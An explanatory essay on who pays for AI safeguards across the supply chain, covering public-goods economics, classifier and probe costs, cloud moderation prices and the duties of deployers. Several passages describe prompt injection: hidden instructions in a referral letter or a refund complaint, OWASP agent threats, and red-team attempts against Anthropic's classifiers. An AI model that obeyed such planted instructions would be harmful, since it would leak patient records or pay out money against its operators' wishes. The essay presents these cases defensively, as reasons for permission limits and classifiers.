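# Who pays for safeguards along the AI supply chain, and whether too little is spent

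## The AI supply chain and the economics of paying for safety

The AI supply chain is the set of firms that an AI product passes through, from the trained model to the application people use. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it or releases it. Deployers build or run applications on someone else's model, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, a tutoring app or a program that drafts contracts. Any of these firms can add safeguards, which are technical measures or procedures that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Vendors, which are independent firms that sell safeguards to deployers or platforms, can add them too.

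Safeguards cost money, and some of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people who had no say in the purchase. So it is unclear which firm should build and pay for them, and whether firms together spend too little. The model provider could supply safeguards with the model, each deployer could build its own or buy them from a vendor, or firms and governments could fund shared tools that everyone uses. Social media companies have faced much the same choice for two decades in content moderation, which means finding and removing illegal or harmful posts, and much of the evidence comes from that work.

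The word "chain" is a simplification. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, press releases and company blogs for organisations connected to 36 large model providers. They found about 9,700, but the map is incomplete because private deals leave no trace in such documents. They call a firm upstream of another when it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and they call the firm that receives it downstream. One firm can be both. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot, so it is both a provider and a deployer. When many organisations jointly produce a system, it is hard to say whose job it was to prevent a given harm.

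### One product and its layers

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes a summary for the patient's record. At least four organisations are behind it. One trains a large language model. A healthcare software firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on specialised data from two unrelated hospitals, and a clinic buys the result. The software might occasionally record the wrong dose of a drug.

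Training offers the earliest chance to prevent this. The provider can train the model to stick to what the doctor said and to mark gaps instead of filling them, and the software firm can reinforce this with further training on medical examples. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream firm cannot always reverse a choice made upstream, and that an update to the underlying model can break working products.

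The next safeguard is a classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. It can run on the provider's servers, inside the medical software, or at a vendor that receives a copy of the text. A provider's classifier processes traffic from every deployer, so it suits content that is harmful anywhere, such as instructions for making a weapon. A check that compares each dose with the normal range for that drug makes sense only in a medical product, and only the software firm has a reason to build it.

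Limits on permissions restrict what a model's errors can do, without making those errors less frequent. The software might be allowed to read one patient's record and write a draft, but not to sign the note, order a prescription or send anything outside the clinic. If a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to forward the record to a stranger, the software cannot carry it out. The software firm and the clinic have to set these limits, because they control the record system and the model provider does not.

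After that, the doctor can read the draft and correct it before signing. Human review catches errors that nobody anticipated, but it takes time that the clinic bought the software to save, and this cost doesn't appear in anyone's software budget.

Incident response means noticing that a wrong dose has got through, stopping further harm and repairing the cause. Several layers of the supply chain have to act together. The doctor spots the error, the clinic reports it, the software firm searches for other notes with the same fault, and the provider may have to correct the model. Tracing the fault is hard because no one can take the finished system apart to see which component caused it, and Hopkins and colleagues compare the components of an AI product to a blended soup for this reason. Intermediaries make tracing harder still. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025),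 they add layers of their own, such as safe-mode settings, while users of AI services often see little of what happened upstream.

So no single firm can do all the safety work. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* considers the same kind of product and assigns general evaluation and documentation to the model maker, and clinical validation and error monitoring to the medical software firm. The model maker cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software firm cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model. Some risks, such as toxic or stereotyped output, are a concern in many applications, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) note in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, while others, such as medical malpractice, are specific to one domain.

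### What kind of good a safeguard is

Whether anyone will pay for a safeguard depends partly on whether its maker can charge for it. Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and no one can easily be excluded from it. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the other combinations. Oil is a private good because one person's use leaves less for others and the owner can exclude people. Ocean fish are a common good because each catch leaves fewer, but nobody can fence off the sea. A satellite network is a club good because many people can use it at once, but the operator can refuse service.

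Safeguards can be different kinds of economic goods. A published paper on how to train models to admit uncertainty is close to a public good, since any firm can read it and reading it uses nothing up. It isn't a pure public good because applying it takes skilled staff and computing power, which are scarce and which firms can keep for themselves. A hosted classifier, which runs on its owner's servers and answers queries over the internet, is a club good. The owner can sell access and cut off anyone who stops paying. The doctor's ten minutes of review are a private good, because time spent on one note can't be spent on another.

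Public goods encourage free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for while contributing less or nothing. If a rival will publish a good testing method anyway, a firm saves money by waiting for it. When enough firms wait, the result is underprovision, meaning that more safeguards would be worth their cost to everyone affected, but no one supplies them. Blomquist and colleagues apply this to AI, where a company that invests in safety bears the full cost and much of the benefit goes to others. Charging for access removes the free riding, but a price high enough to pay for development can turn away small deployers who would have been cheap to serve.

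An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. It can cause underprovision even when the seller can exclude everyone who doesn't pay. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore give an example from antivirus software around 2000, which they credit to the economist Hal Varian. A consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk. But a typical virus of the time used the infected computer to attack a company's website, and few people would spend $20 to prevent an attack on someone else. Antivirus firms could easily exclude people who did not pay, but the beneficiaries were not the customers. Similarly, a clinic's choice of software affects its patients, who are not the ones buying it.

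Economies of scale have the opposite effect. They occur when the cost per user falls as the number of users rises. They are extreme in software because most of the expense goes into making and maintaining the first copy.

### Four hundred deployers and one classifier

A hypothetical example shows how scale and externalities interact. A classifier costs $1 million a year to maintain, plus $5,000 a year for each deployer that connects to it. With the classifier, each of 400 deployers would avoid $20,000 a year of its own losses, such as refunds, complaints and staff time, and prevent $30,000 a year of harm to outsiders.

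If every deployer builds its own classifier, each pays $1,005,000 and the total is $402 million. No deployer does this, and none should, because the benefit per deployer is only $50,000 even when harm to outsiders is included. If one firm builds the classifier and connects all 400 deployers, the cost is $1 million plus 400 times $5,000, or $3 million, which is $7,500 each. Every deployer buys, because spending $7,500 saves it $20,000.

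Now the firm considers an upgrade that catches subtler errors. It costs $6 million, or $15,000 per deployer. It would save each deployer $10,000, or $4 million in total, and spare outsiders $8 million of harm. The benefits total $12 million, twice the cost, but the firm needs $15,000 from each deployer and none will pay more than $10,000.

| | Cost | Worth to deployers | Worth to outsiders | What happens |
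|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer builds its own classifier | $402 million | $8 million | $12 million | No one builds |
| One firm builds it for all | $3 million | $8 million | $12 million | All buy at $7,500 |
| Upgrade to the shared classifier | $6 million | $4 million | $8 million | Worth having, but does not sell |

The first failure is one of scale, and a business can fix it by building the classifier once and selling it to enough customers. At cost price, it needs 67 deployers, because with 66 each one's share would be slightly more than the $20,000 it saves. The $12 million benefit to outsiders is a by-product and plays no part in the decision. An externality therefore need not keep a safeguard off the market when the buyers' own benefit already covers the cost.

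The externality does keep deployers from funding the upgrade. Sharing the cost more widely cannot help, since all 400 deployers already share it. A government or a charity could cover the $2 million gap between the cost and what deployers would pay. Alternatively, a rule could make deployers pay for at least a quarter of the harm to outsiders, which would raise the upgrade's value to each deployer from $10,000 to at least $15,000, enough to cover its share of the cost. Simply asking deployers to behave responsibly would mean asking each of them to lose $5,000 a year.

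The example assumes that deployers know their own losses and can tell that the classifier works. Neither is a given.

### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

In the example, each deployer's purchase protects that deployer's own users. Often, though, safety depends on how the efforts of several firms combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually added the contributions up, but that the level everyone gets may instead equal the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). If three firms put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the sum is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9.

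All three occur in AI. Finding ways to trick a popular model depends mostly on the sum, because each deployer that tests the model and reports what it finds adds to the stock of known faults. The weakest link decides the outcome when a person wants help writing malicious software and can choose among providers. Even if five refuse, the sixth, with the laxest safeguards, sets the level of protection. The results of research tend to depend on the best shot. Blomquist and colleagues mention formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. If one laboratory found a way to do this for AI models and others could copy it, the second-best method would hardly matter.

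Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be much milder under the weakest link than under the sum, and worse under the best shot. Under the weakest link, no firm can rely on the others to make up for it, because cutting its effort below theirs lowers the overall level for everyone, including itself. Under the best shot, every firm but the leader can stop work without any loss, so each hopes that another will lead. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where participants chose in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

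Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems whose reliability depends on *F*, which is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the participants' efforts, depending on the case. Each participant chooses an effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system works. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), which rises with *F* at a decreasing rate, so the participant's expected payoff is *P*(*F*)·*v* − *c*·*x*.

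Suppose there are *n* identical participants, with *v* and *c* both equal to 1. In the sum case, each participant stops adding effort when the rate at which it raises *P* falls to *c*/*v*, here 1, because any further unit would cost them more than it brings them. The same unit is worth *n* times as much to the group, so the ideal effort grows with the number of participants while the actual effort stays the same. In the weakest-link case, another unit of safety requires a unit from everybody. The group's cost and benefit are both *n* times those of a single member, so the group and each member face the same trade-off, and voluntary effort can reach the ideal.

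However, any lower level at which everyone matches everyone else is also stable, because no one gains by being the only one to do more. When participants differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Model providers differ a great deal, and the one that sets the level may be a small firm with little reputation to lose. Varian also counts only the participants' own benefits. If the benefits to others, such as patients or potential victims of a cyberattack, are included, even identical firms that coordinate perfectly will do too little.

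Hirshleifer finds the best-shot case worse than the sum case, but Varian finds it no worse. They differ because Varian assumes that each extra unit of effort costs a participant the same as the last. Under that assumption, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work even in the sum case, and the rest free ride. The best-shot case therefore involves no less sharing. Hirshleifer's ranking is the better guide where firms would share the testing of a model.

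### Who should act, and who ends up paying

One traditional answer to who should prevent a harm is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Anderson and Moore describe what can happen when liability falls on someone else. American banks were generally liable for card fraud and had to refund a customer unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly avoid liability by insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that no one would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

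For AI, the least-cost avoider changes with the harm. If a flaw sits in the base model, one repair by the provider serves every deployer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) builds a theoretical model in which the provider's safety training benefits all the firms downstream, while a deployer's own training benefits only that deployer. The medical software firm can guard against doses outside the normal range more cheaply than the provider can, because it already has the drug tables and knows the clinics. Varian, following the legal economist Steven Shavell, notes that the least-cost avoider doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances, one of which is when safety depends on the sum of the parties' efforts. When safety depends on the weakest link, making one party liable for everything gives the others no reason to keep up their part, so courts need a standard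 of care that each party has to meet.

Lawmakers can choose which firm must act, but they have far less control over which firm bears the cost, because a firm with a new cost can raise its prices. Suppose a law obliges the model provider to supply the $3 million classifier. The provider adds $7,500 to each deployer's access fee, and the deployers pay what they would have paid a vendor. They may in turn charge clinics more. In Tsoy's model, where the provider and the deployers bargain over fees, moving part of an existing liability from the deployers to the provider raises the access fee but changes neither safety investment nor anyone's profits. Creating a new liability does change what firms invest.

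In practice, fees adjust less smoothly than in an economic model. A contract may fix the fee for years, and a provider that lets anyone download its model for free has no fee to raise. Customers who can go elsewhere also limit any increase. In the upgrade example, if the law requires the provider to supply the upgrade and the deployers have no alternative, the provider can charge each of them the full $15,000, leaving each $5,000 worse off. If they can switch to a provider the law doesn't cover, the original provider can recover only the $10,000 that the upgrade is worth to each deployer, and it loses $2 million a year. The outsiders get their $8 million of protection in both cases, as long as the provider stays in business.

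## The case for safeguards supplied by the model provider

Bundling means supplying a safeguard as part of the model service, so deployers that rent the model don't choose or pay for the safeguard separately. Car buyers get seat belts in the same way.

One argument for bundling safeguards with the model is that somebody pays to develop them only once. In 2022 OpenAI gave its customers a free classifier for harmful content. Deployers could then skip building and maintaining their own, which OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* described as an extensive process. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would be perfect, and that a later update improved accuracy across forty languages. A tutoring app with pupils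 in two countries would never pay to add the other languages, but letting it use a classifier that already supports them costs almost nothing.

A provider also sees more misuse than any single customer. If someone who wants help with a crime tries several applications, each deployer sees one odd request, while their shared provider may see the whole series. Traffic from many customers also makes errors easier to measure. If a classifier wrongly stops one request in 2,000, a deployer with 10,000 requests a month will see about five cases, too few to tell whether the next version is better or worse. A provider can test that version on all its customers' traffic.

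A provider can use bundling to fund safeguards that nobody would buy separately, such as the $15,000 upgrade that the 400 deployers turned down. If the provider builds the upgrade into the model service and raises the access fee to match, a deployer whose earnings from the model far exceed the increase will complain but stay, unless a rival offers an equally good model without the upgrade for less. The cheaper a safeguard is to run, the less a rival gains by leaving it out, so much of the case for voluntary bundling depends on running costs.

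### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures on the extra computing and refusals caused by classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, and they guarded a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, though this figure is rough because it represents only about 19 conversations.

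Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, concede in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that costs of this size limited the system's use. Their replacement refuses 0.05% of real customer requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the replacement adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It recognised harm better but needed 50% more computing. They then put a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. This one checks everything and passes about a tenth to the original classifier, which makes the final decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it never refuses anything itself. In the final design, a probe, a very small classifier that reads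 the model's internal calculations, takes over the first check.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check on everything, costly check on about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe on everything, costly check on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

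The saving from the last step can be estimated from the cost per exchange, which is the cost of the first check plus the share of exchanges passed on times the cost of the second. If the second check costs 1, the cheap classifier costs about 0.33 and passes on 10% of exchanges, so the pair costs about 0.43, over three quarters of it for the first check. A probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%, so the total falls to roughly 0.055, an eighth as much. Much of the saving in the step before came from ordinary engineering, since an updated version of the expensive classifier by itself cost a third as much to run.

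Refusals have fallen less than the drop from 0.38 percentage points to 0.05% suggests, because the two figures come from different measurements on different models. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% counts every flagged request, harmless or not, from a shadow run in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

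The cost figure is more reliable, but it depends on which model the classifiers protect. Opus is a large model, and the same second check would add a larger share to the cost of running a small one. The saving does not seem to have come from a weaker check. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The final system's rate is imprecise, however, because it is based on a single weakness.

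These percentages leave out the cost of training the classifiers and paying the testers, which hardly grows with the number of deployers.

### Reading the model's own activations

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it produces the next token. The computer normally discards these activations after use. A linear probe multiplies each one by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be harmful.

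The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model for which they count 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. With one multiplication and one addition per number, a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger it.

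The idea came from an earlier Anthropic experiment. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier a quarter of the model's size. The experiment did not test either method against people trying to defeat it, but the 2026 work later tested the probe this way.

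Google DeepMind has found much the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes for cyber misuse cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same text. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, and training on long prompts directly cost more than ten times as much. New probe designs solved much of this problem, but not that of attackers deliberately disguising their requests.

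*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at the AI company Reflection AI that slows its Beam model's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once. That figure assumes one additional graphics processor to run the probe, which adds to the cost. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. No provider could refuse 5% of ordinary traffic, but ordinary traffic is much easier to classify than those sessions, so the 5% limit is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. Training the probe took over a million labelled passages.

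A deployer or vendor that uses a model over the internet receives the model's text but not its activations. To check that text, it has to run a second model, which costs thousands of times as much as a probe. It also can't buy a ready-made probe, because a probe's weights work with only one particular model. A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can read the activations, and Alfano and colleagues have built their probe into vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models.

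### What providers and clouds charge

Checks of this kind run inside the model service, and their cost is included in the price per token. A deployer has to choose whether to use other safeguards, and sometimes has to pay for them separately.

OpenAI's moderation service is still free within rate limits. A deployer can send it text or images to score, or request scores along with a model's answer. The scores cover 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. The deployer decides what to do with them, because the service doesn't block anything itself. When an application shows the answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so a deployer that wants to check them before showing the answer has to make the user wait.

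Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells its checks separately. *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for its AI service, lists a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units, each up to 1,000 characters, for filtering harmful content and the same for blocking topics the deployer has ruled out. Finding personal data costs $0.10 per 1,000 text units, as does checking whether an answer agrees with its source documents. Simple word lists are free. Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, which screens prompts and answers, is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists 5,000 free text records a month, each up to 1,000 characters, and a charge per 1,000 records beyond that.

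The price list's example is a customer-support chatbot that answers 1,000 questions an hour, with 200 characters per question and 1,500 per answer. That traffic counts as 3,000 text units an hour, for which the two filters together cost $0.90. At roughly four characters per token, the same traffic on Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $5.80 an hour at the standard rate of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the filters would add about 16%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, the answers would cost about $0.50 an hour, so the filters would cost more than the model.

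Google's tool would screen the same chatbot for about 4 cents an hour, or some $30 for a month of continuous use, compared with $648 at AWS. At Google Cloud's introductory prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, $0.75 and $3.75 per million tokens, the screening would cost about 3% of the model bill. The tools do not check exactly the same things, and a real chatbot also sends instructions and earlier messages, which raise the model bill. Still, the two screening prices differ too much to be a good guide to what checking costs.

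These prices have also fallen fast. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 text records, according to Zarfati (2023) in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announces that AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80%, to the present $0.15, so AWS apparently used to charge $0.75 as well. At that price, filtering the chatbot would have cost over $5 an hour.

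AWS and Google Cloud will both screen other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* mentions models from OpenAI and Google, and Google Cloud's Model Armor works with any language model. When they sell this screening, the two clouds resemble safeguard vendors more than model providers that include safeguards with their models. Some deployers will decline an optional safeguard even at a low price, and those that buy will choose the checks that protect themselves.

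### Microsoft's security logs

An audit log records who did what in a computer system, such as who opened which mailbox and when. Microsoft offered some of its more detailed logs only to customers of Purview Audit Premium, a more expensive version of its auditing service. In 2023 a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at about two dozen organisations. CIO Dive reports that the US State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. The department was paying for the premium logs and had written its own detection rule.

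A week after disclosing the breach, Microsoft promised to open more logs to customers who were not paying for premium security (Foley, 2023). Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* attributes the change to close coordination with customers and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all federal civilian agencies using Purview Audit would get the expanded logs whatever their licence (The Hacker News, *Free Logging*, 2024). The announcement came more than six months after the breach came to light. Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically and keep them for 180 days instead of 90.

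CISA says technology companies should provide good audit logs at no extra charge and with no additional configuration. Microsoft has only partly done this. It still reserved longer retention, automated analysis and faster access to the data for premium customers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*.

One department's premium subscription exposed an intrusion that affected some two dozen organisations. This supports bundling, because customers deciding individually whether to pay would ignore the benefit to others.

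But Microsoft could have bundled the logs all along and chose to sell them. It bundled them only after a serious breach and government pressure, so a provider that can bundle a safeguard cheaply won't necessarily do so. The logs were also of no use until somebody at the State Department wrote a rule to search them. An agency without such staff gets less from the free logs, and CISA had to write a guide to using them.

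### Spam filters and the people they block

Email providers included spam protection in their service early on. Sending a message costs nothing, which invited abuse, and charging per message was not viable. *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec 2024), a book on the European Union's law for online platforms, describes how email providers began to classify messages and set suspected spam aside. Users get this protection with their mailbox, without paying extra or setting anything up, and Husovec considers the problem somewhat under control.

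The mistakes hurt people outside the arrangement. Husovec cites a 2023 estimate that Apple Mail and Google's Gmail make up 87% of the market for email clients, the programs in which people read their mail. He notes that senders whom these two companies misclassify struggle to reach anyone. The percentage is only a rough guide to the companies' power, because Apple Mail can also display a mailbox that another company hosts and filters. But a small business whose invoices land in the spam folder has little bargaining power with either company, and it can't move its customers to a different email service.

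A deployer is in a better position than that business because it can switch to another model provider if its current one blocks too many harmless requests. This gives providers a reason to keep false alarms low. The protection is weaker when one model is far better than the rest or when switching means rebuilding the product. Husovec argues that a company's own rules about lawful content lack legitimacy mainly where the market offers little choice. EU law leaves platforms largely free to write such rules but gives users a right to contest individual decisions. A similar right for deployers would limit a model provider's power without removing the safeguard.

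### Objections and replies

One policy for all customers will suit some of them badly, and an average refusal rate can hide this. If biology laboratories sent 1% of a provider's traffic but all of the requests it refused, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the laboratories had 5% of their requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Kramár and colleagues point out that in cyber security, harmful requests look very much like those of people defending their systems. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set their alarm threshold, which is sensible, but a security firm might have chosen differently.

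Providers can partly answer this objection by letting customers customize the filters. AWS lets one account keep several sets of filters for different applications, and Google Cloud lets customers adjust how sensitive its filters are. A single policy is more of an advantage for content about weapons, because a filter that any customer could switch off would protect nobody. Even with these settings, providers don't know the context in which a model is used, and content moderation on large platforms loses nuance for the same reason.

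Relying on one provider also creates a single point of failure, because a flaw in a shared classifier exposes every deployer that depends on it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated the Microsoft breach, similarly warned that cloud providers are a high-value target because the cloud is so widely used (quoted in Material Security's *Takeaways from the Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion Review*, 2024). Updates can cause problems even without an attacker. AWS changes its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing them, and OpenAI warns that improvements to its moderation model may require deployers to recalibrate their own rules.

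Defenders of bundling can reply that most deployers would never build a classifier of their own. Four hundred separately built classifiers would not all fail together, but a repair to one would do nothing for the others. Bundling also leaves a deployer free to add its own check, which helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier erred more independently than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. A deployer's check that uses different data and looks for different problems could help even more.

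A harder objection to answer is that a provider will first bundle the safeguards that protect its own reputation. The cheap probes at Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI screen for help with weapons or cyber attacks, which would bring the provider bad publicity. In 2022 OpenAI supported the use of its free classifier only on content from its own models. Husovec similarly argues that social media companies moderate mainly to keep users and advertisers.

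This kind of self-interest can still be useful. A provider whose name is attached to the misuse of 400 applications has more to lose than any one deployer, so concern for its reputation can lead it to fund some of the safeguards that deployers would not. This applies only to harms that people trace back to the provider. The press is unlikely to blame the model provider for a wrong dose in a patient's record, and none of the 13 categories in OpenAI's free service covers such an error. AWS sells a check that can compare treatment suggestions with medical guidelines, at a list price of $6.80 for 5,000 patient cases a month. But the healthcare firm has to turn the guidelines into rules that the check can apply, which is likely to cost more than the check itself.

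## The case for safeguards built by each deployer

Supporters of deployer-built safeguards think deployers can do most safety work more cheaply than model providers, as when a medical software firm checks drug doses. A provider can remove some faults from a model, but it can't know in detail what counts as harm in a clinic, a bank or a school.

### Harm that depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a request to click. The page behind the link makes it an attack, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. The only way to stop a model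 from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to identify the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful however they are used. They also expect the argument to apply less strongly to bias, accidents and other unintended failures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects blanket statements, because some measures work best in the model and others in the application.

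The phishing example alone does not show that deployers should build the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which usually belong to the recipient's email provider. That provider had no part in writing the message. A deployer can help when it knows more than the model provider about how the model is being used. For example, a firm that sells marketing software can find out who its customer is, where the links lead and whether the recipients signed up.

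Engineers have long assessed the risk of accidents by looking first at where a system will be used. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Researchers studying general-purpose models more often ask whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of where it is used.

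### Failures that need permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or email account. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, draws on a list of threats to agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An attacker might give the agent a new goal, get it to misuse a tool, or exploit access rights the agent should not have. These failures arise only once somebody puts the model into an application with real permissions.

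Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and a customer hides an instruction in a complaint to refund $5,000. If the shop requires a person to approve any refund above $50, the trick could gain the customer at most $50 instead of the full $5,000. The limit reduces the possible loss even though the model is just as likely to follow the hidden instruction. The model's provider doesn't know what the shop sells, so it has no basis for choosing the limit.

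Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide up the duties for agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. The firm that builds an agent should limit its permissions to the task. The firm that runs it should decide which actions need fresh approval, how much autonomy to allow and what to log. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments, so that a misbehaving agent can't reach other systems. The paper singles out the firms that run agents because they "in practice control what agents can do".

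### The broker and its compliance team

The FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill, proposed to make AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute argues against the bill in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, applying the least-cost-avoider test. A broker that uses a general-purpose model can assign a compliance team to check its business against the rules. The team knows the firm's clients and products, while the model's maker would have to guard against every violation any user might commit.

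Solowey extends the argument to individuals. He thinks even someone with no knowledge of securities law can usually get legal advice on one known activity for less than the provider would spend on a programme covering every activity. This is less convincing, because it compares one person's cost with the provider's cost for everybody. If 100,000 people each need $500 of advice, they will spend $50 million in total, and the provider might build a useful warning system for less. An individual also has to realise that there is something to ask about, whereas the broker has a compliance team whose job is to notice such questions.

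Solowey grants that making the provider liable could save courts the cost of working out who was responsible. But he expects people to sue the provider even when the user was plainly at fault, because the provider has more money.

General safeguards seem to miss much of what a compliance team looks for. A team at the financial data company Bloomberg tested four freely available classifiers on 10,400 questions from exercises in which people tried to make financial AI tools misbehave (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*). Reviewers had marked 5,898 of the questions as risky under a list of risks written for finance, which includes seeking investment advice, leaking confidential information and manipulating a share price. The classifiers caught between 7% and 22% of the risky questions.

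The researchers then added the financial categories to the classifiers' instructions. The best detection rate rose to 35%, but the classifier that achieved it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, up from none.

Part of the gap arises because Bloomberg's list counts questions unrelated to finance as violations, which general classifiers aren't designed to catch. But the classifiers also struggled with content they were built to catch, such as violence, hate and weapons. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a reported score of 0.94 out of 1 on its own test data, but it scored 0.34 on this kind of content in the Bloomberg questions. Gehrmann and colleagues changed only the classifiers' instructions. Retraining the classifiers on financial examples might have worked better, but someone who knows finance would still have had to supply the examples.

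### What only the deployer can do

Four tasks depend on knowledge or authority that the deployer has and the provider lacks. Deployers can share some of the tools for these tasks, but they have to redo much of the work for each application.

| Task | What deployers can share | What each deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | Isolated environments and access-control software | Decide which records, tools and actions the model may use |
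| Validate the product for its field | Testing software and methods | Collect cases from its own work and have experts judge the answers |
| Arrange human review | Screens for approving or rejecting an action | Pay a qualified person for the time |
| Respond to users | Complaint forms and tracking software | Find out what went wrong and put it right |

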